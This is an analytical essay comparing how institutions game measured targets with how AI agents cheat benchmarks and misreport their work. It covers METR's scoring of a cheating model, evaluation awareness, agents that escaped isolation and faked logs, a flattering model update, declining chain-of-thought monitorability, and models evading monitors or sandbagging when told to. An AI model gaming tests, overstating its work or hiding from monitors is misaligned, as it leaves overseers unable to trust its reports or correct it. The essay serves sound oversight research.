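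*AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which agents had to build other agents, found nine reports that the record did not support. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion was wrong. Careless reporting would also have led some agents to report failure when they had succeeded. The numbers are small, but Soviet plan reports also erred by overstating success.

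It is less clear whether the problem is growing. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions and counted how often developers objected to something an agent had done. About 23 per cent of these objections involved a false account of the agent's own work. That share rose over time, but the overall rate of objections fell, so developers may have objected to false reports less often. For example, if objections fell from 100 to 70 per thousand sessions while the share about false reports rose from 20 to 25 per cent, objections to false reports would fall from 20 to 17.5 per thousand sessions. The count also leaves out every false report that nobody noticed, which are the ones Christiano worries about.

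In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes how Claude models skipped the harder parts of large tasks and then presented the work as finished. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not, which a Soviet director who had invented a quarter of his output would hardly have done. Greenblatt suspects the cause is a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than a plan to deceive. He was using the models on unusually hard tasks, and he thought it about 70 per cent likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. He expected it to last longer on work where even experts disagree about quality.

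Asking another AI system to check the work helps, but Greenblatt found that the write-up sometimes misled reviewers, especially if nobody had told them to look for cheating. Yang and colleagues got better results by giving a model detailed instructions for comparing each claim with the log. It found 87 per cent of the unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the same model was simply asked whether the report contained any such claims, it found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. Inspectors in England did something similar when they compared emergency calls with recorded crimes. Both methods work because they check a report against a separate record, provided that the agent cannot alter the log.

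### The flattering model and the checks that missed it

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with an added reward for users' thumbs-up clicks, which is a case of training a model to please the users who rate it instead of serving them. The way the update passed OpenAI's checks looks more like a case of an overseer accepting good news.

OpenAI says that its standard tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and the launch process included no test for it. The company chose to rely on the test and trial results over the expert testers' impressions.

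The trial with users was a poor audit measure because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not it gives good advice. The regulators of Stafford Hospital made a similar mistake when each relied on another's opinion. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

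OpenAI corrected itself much faster than most of the institutions did. It changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery even before it began withdrawing the update. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It was able to act quickly partly because anyone who reads a gushing answer can recognise the flattery. Users would have found it much harder to notice the well-argued wrong answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

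This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

### One model, three scores

Cheating can also make a score impossible to interpret, even when the overseer catches it. This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

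METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50 per cent.

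METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR then had to decide how to score those runs.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this decision. A model attempts tasks of three lengths, 20 times each:

| Time a person needs | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed | Success if cheating counts as failure | If it counts as success | If cheating runs are left out |
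|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 14 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 5 | 9 | 6 | 25% | 70% | 45% |

The model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, depends on how the tester scores cheating. It is 8 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 14 hours if the cheating runs are left out. If cheating counts as success, the rate stays above 50 per cent throughout the test, so the tester has to guess the time horizon. If the rate kept falling by 5 points each time the task length doubled, as it does between 8 and 16 hours, it would reach 50 per cent at 256 hours, which is longer than any task in the test.

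The real results for Sol followed the same pattern. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated the time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

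None of the three figures is a good measure of what Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. METR did not regard any of the figures as robust, and relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

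Chicago's school district faced the same difficulty with altered answer sheets, since it couldn't tell from a changed answer whether the pupil knew the right one. It could find out by retesting the class under close supervision. METR could also close the loopholes and run the tasks again, although a capable model might find new loopholes.

METR's independence was limited too. A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

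### How often models cheat

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other publicly available model it had tested with the same basic setup, but it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Task difficulty also seems to matter. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports METR's finding that 16 per cent of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Stephen Shenfield suggested a similar link between task difficulty and cheating among Soviet managers.

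Newer comparisons show large differences between models. CheatBench, a test built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 per cent for Google's Gemini and 78 per cent for xAI's Grok. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and controls their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, though it developed some of its other tests with Nvidia.

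A model's measured rate of cheating depends on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench, 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's scenarios, and about 30 per cent on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). All three tests were designed to offer opportunities for cheating, so none of them measures the rate in ordinary use. But Gemini and Grok models did badly on both of the larger comparisons, so the differences between developers are less likely to be accidents of one test.

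These differences also suggest that training on a score need not make a model cheat often. All the leading developers use reinforcement learning, yet their models' cheating rates on the same scenarios range from less than 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. A researcher behind CheatBench told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating too.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that should have been working in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation of their hacking skills. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 activity records from the incident contained clear evidence of faked entries. This is the closest match to altered answer sheets or relabelled crime reports, because agents falsified the record that an inspector would use.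 Checks against an agent's log, including the successful ones by Yang and colleagues, therefore need a log that the agent cannot write to.

### Better behaviour during a test

Doctors in England said that hospitals had brought in extra staff while officials were measuring waits in emergency departments. An AI system could do something similar if it recognised a test and behaved better than usual, and the lowest rates of cheating would then be the least informative. Researchers call an AI system's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

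In November 2026, peralice reported an experiment that tried to measure how telling models they are in a benchmark affects their cheating. The experiment used a test environment built to tempt models into cheating, and compared runs with and without a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it.

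The first figures alone suggest that Fable 5.2 was much more honest than Fable 5.1, but this may not be true. If Fable 5.2 recognised half of the unlabelled runs as tests without being told and cheated in 7 per cent of those, it must have cheated in 61 per cent of the rest to reach 34 per cent overall. That would be no improvement on Fable 5.1.

peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and later withdrew a more alarming title. But one detail shows how an overseer can be misled. On most environments in the wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 hardly seemed to cheat at all, and peralice at first took the few runs that the grading program had flagged for errors by the grader. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. The alarm had been right, and the report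 had been convincing enough to discredit it.

Anthropic publishes its own measure of evaluation awareness. For each transcript in a set of automated tests, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test seems to have affected something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of transcripts reached this level for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so the Mythos 5.2 result and peralice's experiment concern the same model.

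The published score does not measure whether the model behaved better or worse when it recognised a test, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving this out, because readers cannot tell how far to discount the company's other safety results. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same regardless would score low on this measure and pose no problem for testers. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its written principles for Claude.

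OpenAI reports a similar trend. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company now also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, and its rate of 0.8 per cent may reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. According to the same safety report, it was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when describing its work, so any improvement was uneven.

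METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because a developer that can detect and report such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. That reasoning alone would leave a developer with no good result, so METR wants access to companies' internal systems to tell whether models are behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour. Another way to tell is to sample reports from ordinary work, as Yang and colleagues did, because a model that behaves well only in tests would still misbehave there.

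## Where the comparison between institutions and AI fails

A developer can change one line of an AI agent's instructions, rerun the task, and see whether the agent cheats again, which a ministry can't do with a hospital manager. But a hospital has nurses who may tell a reporter about cheating, whereas a thousand copies of one model have much the same dispositions, so one copy is less likely to expose another. The table lists the main differences and shows whether each makes the danger larger or smaller for AI than for institutions.

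| What differs | Institutions | AI systems | Danger with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and intent | Staff usually know the outcome and choose to game | Training shapes a model that may intend nothing | Unclear |
| Restraint | Careers, fear and professional ethics | Whatever training instilled | Unclear |
| Insiders | Many people, any of whom may talk | Copies with shared dispositions | Larger |
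| Search | Managers find and copy tricks over years | Training tries far more strategies | Larger |
| Inspection | Overseers see records and hear testimony | Developers can also rerun, test and partly read a model | Smaller, but less so with newer models |
| People who feel the failure | Patients and buyers notice it themselves | Users notice some failures but cannot judge others | Unclear, as it depends on the task |
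| Size of the lie | Large lies often need accomplices | A false report may need none | Larger for reports and advice |

### What staff know and what restrains them

A teacher in Atlanta who changed a wrong answer knew what the pupil had written, but a model that falsely claims to have read every file may have no comparable knowledge of what it did. If such claims score well, training makes them more likely, whether or not anything in the model checks them against its actions.

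An unthinking habit of misreporting is in one way easier for an overseer to catch, because the model won't have prepared for an audit as a knowing liar can. When Ryan Greenblatt asked Claude models whether they had followed all his instructions, they typically admitted that they had not. But people who cheat knowingly can also stop when they expect to get caught, which is presumably why suspicious erasures fell in Georgia after the state revealed that it was counting them. The threat of getting caught gives a model no reason to change an unthinking habit, so the developer may have to retrain it. Some educators in Atlanta confessed to what they knew, but if nothing in a model ever registered the truth, the model can't confess it, and its overseer needs the activity log.

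Conscience limits what many people will do. Harrison cites experiments by Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely in which most people were comfortable bending the truth a little in their own favour, but felt severe psychological distress beyond some threshold. Daniele Fanelli's review of surveys of scientists found the same pattern. About 2 per cent admitted fabricating data, while 34 per cent admitted lesser offences such as dropping inconvenient data points.

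A model has a threshold like this only if training gives it one. If the people and programs that grade its answers penalise only the lies they catch, the threshold may settle where graders stop noticing lies rather than where a person would feel ashamed. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 article by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that people often stubbornly ignore even obvious ways to raise a score, but that an AI model will not. The claim about models is too strong, because at least one model hardly ever cheated in test scenarios where others usually did, though it may have recognised that it was being tested.

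Fear also caused much of the gaming in institutions. A model has no job to lose, but training pushes it towards a higher score even without fear.

### Copies that share one set of dispositions

A conspiracy in an office gets riskier as it grows. Harrison found fewer medium-sized groups among the Soviet fraud cases than he would expect if groups of every size had been equally likely to get caught. He infers that groups of about three to five people concealed fraud best, because they had enough people to vouch for one another but few enough that none was likely to defect. The inference depends on the sizes of the undetected groups, which nobody knows. But the largest group in the party's files had 76 people, and cases with more than five people accounted for over half of everyone accused.

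Suppose 12 people conspire in a fraud, and each has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reveals it is 46 per cent. Suppose instead that 12 copies of a model do the same work, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is the sort that would report the fraud. If the copies all behave alike, the chance that any of them reports it is still 5 per cent, and it would be the same with 12,000 copies. Real copies vary somewhat, because they get different instructions and their answers are partly random. A developer could tell some copies to look for fraud, but a blind spot in the model would remain in all of them.

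Uniformity across copies of a model also helps testers. If they find that a model fakes its records under certain conditions, they learn something about every copy, whereas catching one dishonest clerk reveals little about other clerks.

Shared dispositions matter most when one AI system checks another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such checking as typical practice. In one of the institute's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the earlier model's full written reasoning.

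The institute warns that models of the same family may have similar blind spots. That could explain why the reviewer missed some violations, but not why more evidence made the reviewer worse. Perhaps the written reasoning contained excuses that the reviewer accepted. OpenAI's safety documentation does not explain the result or state how many records the comparison covered. A reviewer from another developer would have helped separate the two explanations, but OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

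### How fast a trick spreads

The most ambitious frauds by Soviet managers, joint ventures between buyers and sellers, took more than a decade to spread. Harrison finds none in the party's wartime files and only the first few in the late Stalin years. Each manager had to hear of the trick, understand it, find partners and decide that it was worth the risk.

Gasser and colleagues point out that a model can learn to game a test during training without anyone having to understand the test, design a way round it and carry it out, because the score determines how the model is adjusted. A trick that appears by chance in one answer in ten thousand can become a habit if it earns a high reward.

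This argument applies fully only to scores that developers use in training. If a company keeps a test out of training, a person still has to read the result and decide what to change. Even then, the test can lose its value, because a company that builds 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best result has selected partly for error in the score, as a police chief does when promoting officers based on reported figures. But selecting among 20 versions is much weaker pressure than adjusting a model thousands of times to raise its score.

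Developers can also remove a trick faster than a state can. The Soviet government had to find and discipline managers one by one, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o from every user within days of learning about the problem.

### Rerunning, testing and reading a model

In 2020 Clarke argued that human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, which is why people who tampered with CompStat figures risked getting caught, and that AI systems might be harder to understand. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine-learning systems are far more interpretable than people, so replacing people with them one at a time should not make much difference. He added, however, that a single system that replaced a whole institution might be harder to understand than the institution. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor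 put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because one can ask the editor.

Since then, developers have gained several ways to examine a model that no ministry has for its staff, such as replaying an incident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew beforehand what had happened, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack. The system did catch a live incident in September, when a model in training used a configuration fault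 to reach the internet. It flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Developers can also stage a hundred thousand situations to see what a model does, whereas a police chief can hardly stage a hundred burglaries to see how his officers record them. These tests lose value if the model recognises them. In a November 2026 study described by Exame, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of the real sessions examined from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

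The third advantage is that many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is the closest thing to reading a manager's mind. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a plan to cheat may appear in it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. They acknowledged that this would miss some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be "fragile".

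A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reached its answer. In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for these answers. But leaving a hint out isn't always deceptive. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them.

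### OpenAI's findings on Astra

Developers can rely less on a model's written reasoning if the model can control what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that cannot adjust its reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan.

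Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, said that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's detailed safety report calls the loss of monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

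OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra concealed messages inside innocent-looking text. It also considered Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra more often did what its developers intended. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

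These findings are difficult to combine because a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when misbehaviour has become harder to detect. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave 100 times. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of Sol's cases but only 40 per cent of Astra's, Sol gets 80 flags and Astra gets 40, so Astra appears to misbehave half as often. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra stayed within its limits more often, so the improvement may well be real.

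In November, OpenAI examined why its models had become less monitorable since GPT-5. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text, and models with certain design changes, could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over the reasoning they did write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. Inc. Russia notes that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

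Some of this decline results from developers' design choices. Astra uses a "looped" version of the transformer, the standard design for language models, which lets the model process a query several times without writing out each round. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. A developer can keep reasoning readable by using a smaller model that writes more, which according to Inc. Russia can sometimes match a larger model that writes less. But producing the longer text takes more computing power, and a company that serves millions of users would need that extra power for every answer.

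Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers described a tool that estimates which ideas the model is "poised to verbalize" at a given moment. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the tool measures how each pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. It could therefore reveal an idea that the model has not written down. But the tool does not pick up most of a model's processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the processing it picks up to planning a shopping trip, and the rest to adjusting one's posture. If a model overstates its work out of habit, the cause may be more like adjusting posture, and the tool might miss it.

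OpenAI already uses a simpler method of this kind. According to Business Today, the first layer of its monitoring looks for known patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then review the reasoning and actions. So developers still have far better access to a model than a ministry has to a hospital manager's thoughts. But the written reasoning is the easiest part for people to read, and AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

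### When people would stop noticing

Many institutional failures became known because somebody suffered from them. Residents of Cheliabinsk could see for themselves that their new building had no roof. Users of AI often have the same advantage, since a programmer soon notices if a program does not run. This advantage disappears when the harm comes late, as with bad advice about a pension, or when the user cannot judge the work, as with a long review of files she has not read. The same is true when the work goes to another AI system that has not been instructed to report problems.

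An AI system can also talk each user out of a doubt individually, which institutions could seldom do on a large scale. Police officers discouraged victims from reporting crimes, but they had limited time and were not especially good at persuading them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the average change in the direction the persuader wanted, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI system about something unpolitical.

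| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to a debater's length and speed | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for an average of about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

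The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05).

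AI also changed how much people donated. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The persuasive effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is only somewhat reassuring for an overseer, because people usually decide whether to approve a report soon after reading it.

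The experiments are weaker evidence about people who have seen a failure for themselves, because participants talked with strangers about policies they might read about in a newspaper. A patient still waiting for an operation knows she hasn't had it, and probably no number of claims would convince her otherwise. Persuasion is a greater threat when an overseer has to rely on what he is told, as in most reviews of research, code and financial plans. In such reviews, the results suggest he could take the simple precaution of insisting on short reports and taking the time to check each claim, although the experiments didn't test whether this improves oversight.

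A society can also fail to act on problems that many people notice. Clarke points out that misinformation can prevent a response without convincing anyone, by distracting people who are trying to understand the problem. He is unsure whether faster change would help. The slow response to climate change suggests that sudden harm is easier to see than gradual harm, but sudden harm leaves less time to correct the cause.

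### Would AI's lies stay small?

Emigrants from the Soviet Union told the interviewer Susan Linz that "nobody complains about small errors" but that large-scale falsification was dangerous. If AI systems faced a similar limit, their false reports might do only modest harm.

The limit looks weaker in the archives than the emigrants remembered. Among party investigations that give a figure, the median fraud was nearly 16 per cent of the plan, and the largest was almost 65 per cent. Harrison also found that these frauds lasted seven to eight months on average. The emigrants were mostly low-level staff who often knew of events only at second hand, but the files are biased towards large frauds, which were more likely to attract an investigation. Large frauds may have been rare, as the emigrants said, but investigators did not always find them quickly or punish them severely.

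Whatever limits there were on false reporting came from people who needed the missing goods, accomplices who might talk, and managers' own reluctance to tell a big lie. The first limit also applies to AI when somebody uses the result. For example, a customer who ordered a payments program will discover if it doesn't work. The limit applies less well to an agent that reviews the program and reports no defects, because a false review looks the same as a true one until something goes wrong.

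The need for accomplices is even less of a safeguard with AI. A Soviet steel producer needed the buyer's cooperation to misreport, but an AI agent can skip half the files and claim to have read them all without anyone's help. Training might make a model more reluctant to tell large lies than small ones, but there is no reason to expect this if graders miss both.

Small lies can also compound in a chain of AI agents that rely on one another's reports. If each of 20 agents overstates progress by 3 per cent and the next one builds on its figure, the final report is 81 per cent too high. China's grain reports could have grown in the same way in 1958. Checking each step for large lies would find nothing, but an overseer can catch the error by comparing the final figure with the actual progress.

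### AI developers as measured institutions

The evidence about hospitals and schools applies directly to the companies that build AI, even if it turns out to have little bearing on their models. These companies also employ people with careers, and customers, investors and governments judge them by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and by safety reports that the companies write themselves. A great deal of money depends on these judgements. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, as Zvi noted in *AI #192*.

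Gasser and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning. In 2015 American regulators learned that the carmaker's engineers had written software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI developer could do the same deliberately, but it could also get a similar result by accident if training on test-like situations produces a model that behaves well only in those situations.

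Benchmark scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had inadvertently included parts of several benchmarks in the training set, and researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. A higher score might then reflect ability or familiarity with the questions, just as a Texas school's result could reflect skill in mathematics or coaching for the test.

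In its report on Astra, OpenAI volunteered bad news, which is more than most of the Soviet directors did. But it released the model anyway, and outsiders depend heavily on what it lets them examine. For example, it restricted how the British institute could process Astra's reasoning. METR also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. Zvi summed up that test as "More work left to do", but this kind of audit is useful.

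Insiders who might speak up at AI companies face risks familiar from other institutions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who have called for work on monitoring chains of thought to continue. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as fragile. According to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules by sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, and denied that the dismissals were related to their safety concerns. Companies have legitimate secrets, so the dismissals do not prove retaliation, but they may still discourage other employees from talking to outsiders.

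### Proposals for measuring the measures

Gasser and colleagues think that better benchmarks will not be enough, because every benchmark loses value once companies compete on it. Under their principle of "reflexive oversight", oversight bodies would keep checking whether their own tests still work, and regular reviews would replace some fixed targets. For example, if a platform's AI maximises the time people spend on the site, engineers, independent researchers and users would meet periodically to discuss whom it is harming and what would count as evidence of failure. They cite an existing US rule for AI medical devices, which requires a plan for how the system will change in use and how those changes will be checked. A review is harder to game than a number, but reviewers can be persuaded, and the company usually knows the most about the system.

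They also want several separate measures instead of one overall score. A hiring system might have measures of how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at similar rates, and whether it works equally well in new settings. If one model scores 90 on safety and 50 on honesty, and another scores 70 on both, an overseer who sees only their average of 70 cannot tell them apart. More measures also leave less unmeasured work for a developer to neglect. But a regulator still has to decide how much honesty to give up for safety.

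Their third principle is to learn from tests that stop working. They list warning signs that an overseer could watch for:

- scores that suddenly approach the maximum
- leading systems whose results become hard to distinguish
- gains on a benchmark that do not appear in real use
- test questions in the training data

Every major test would also have an expiry date, after which it would count only if someone had shown that it still measured what it should. Expiry dates would not be enough on their own. An American school district changed its test in 1987, and scores on the new test became inflated too. An overseer who replaces a test should also give the old and new versions to the same models for a while, as researchers did with that district's pupils. Otherwise, the overseer will not know whether a change in scores reflects a change in the models or only in the test.

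Gasser and colleagues propose bodies whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations. They compare the present situation to the Hubble telescope, whose flawed mirror passed its tests before launch because the test equipment was wrong and nobody had made an effective independent check. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that much more effort goes into testing AI before release than into monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring after release matters most for checking evaluations, because it supplies a second measurement that can show a test was wrong.

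Such a body would need funding that the companies do not control and access to their systems. It would also need protection in years when it finds nothing wrong and looks like a waste of money. Washington's police department disbanded an independent check of this kind on its crime reports.
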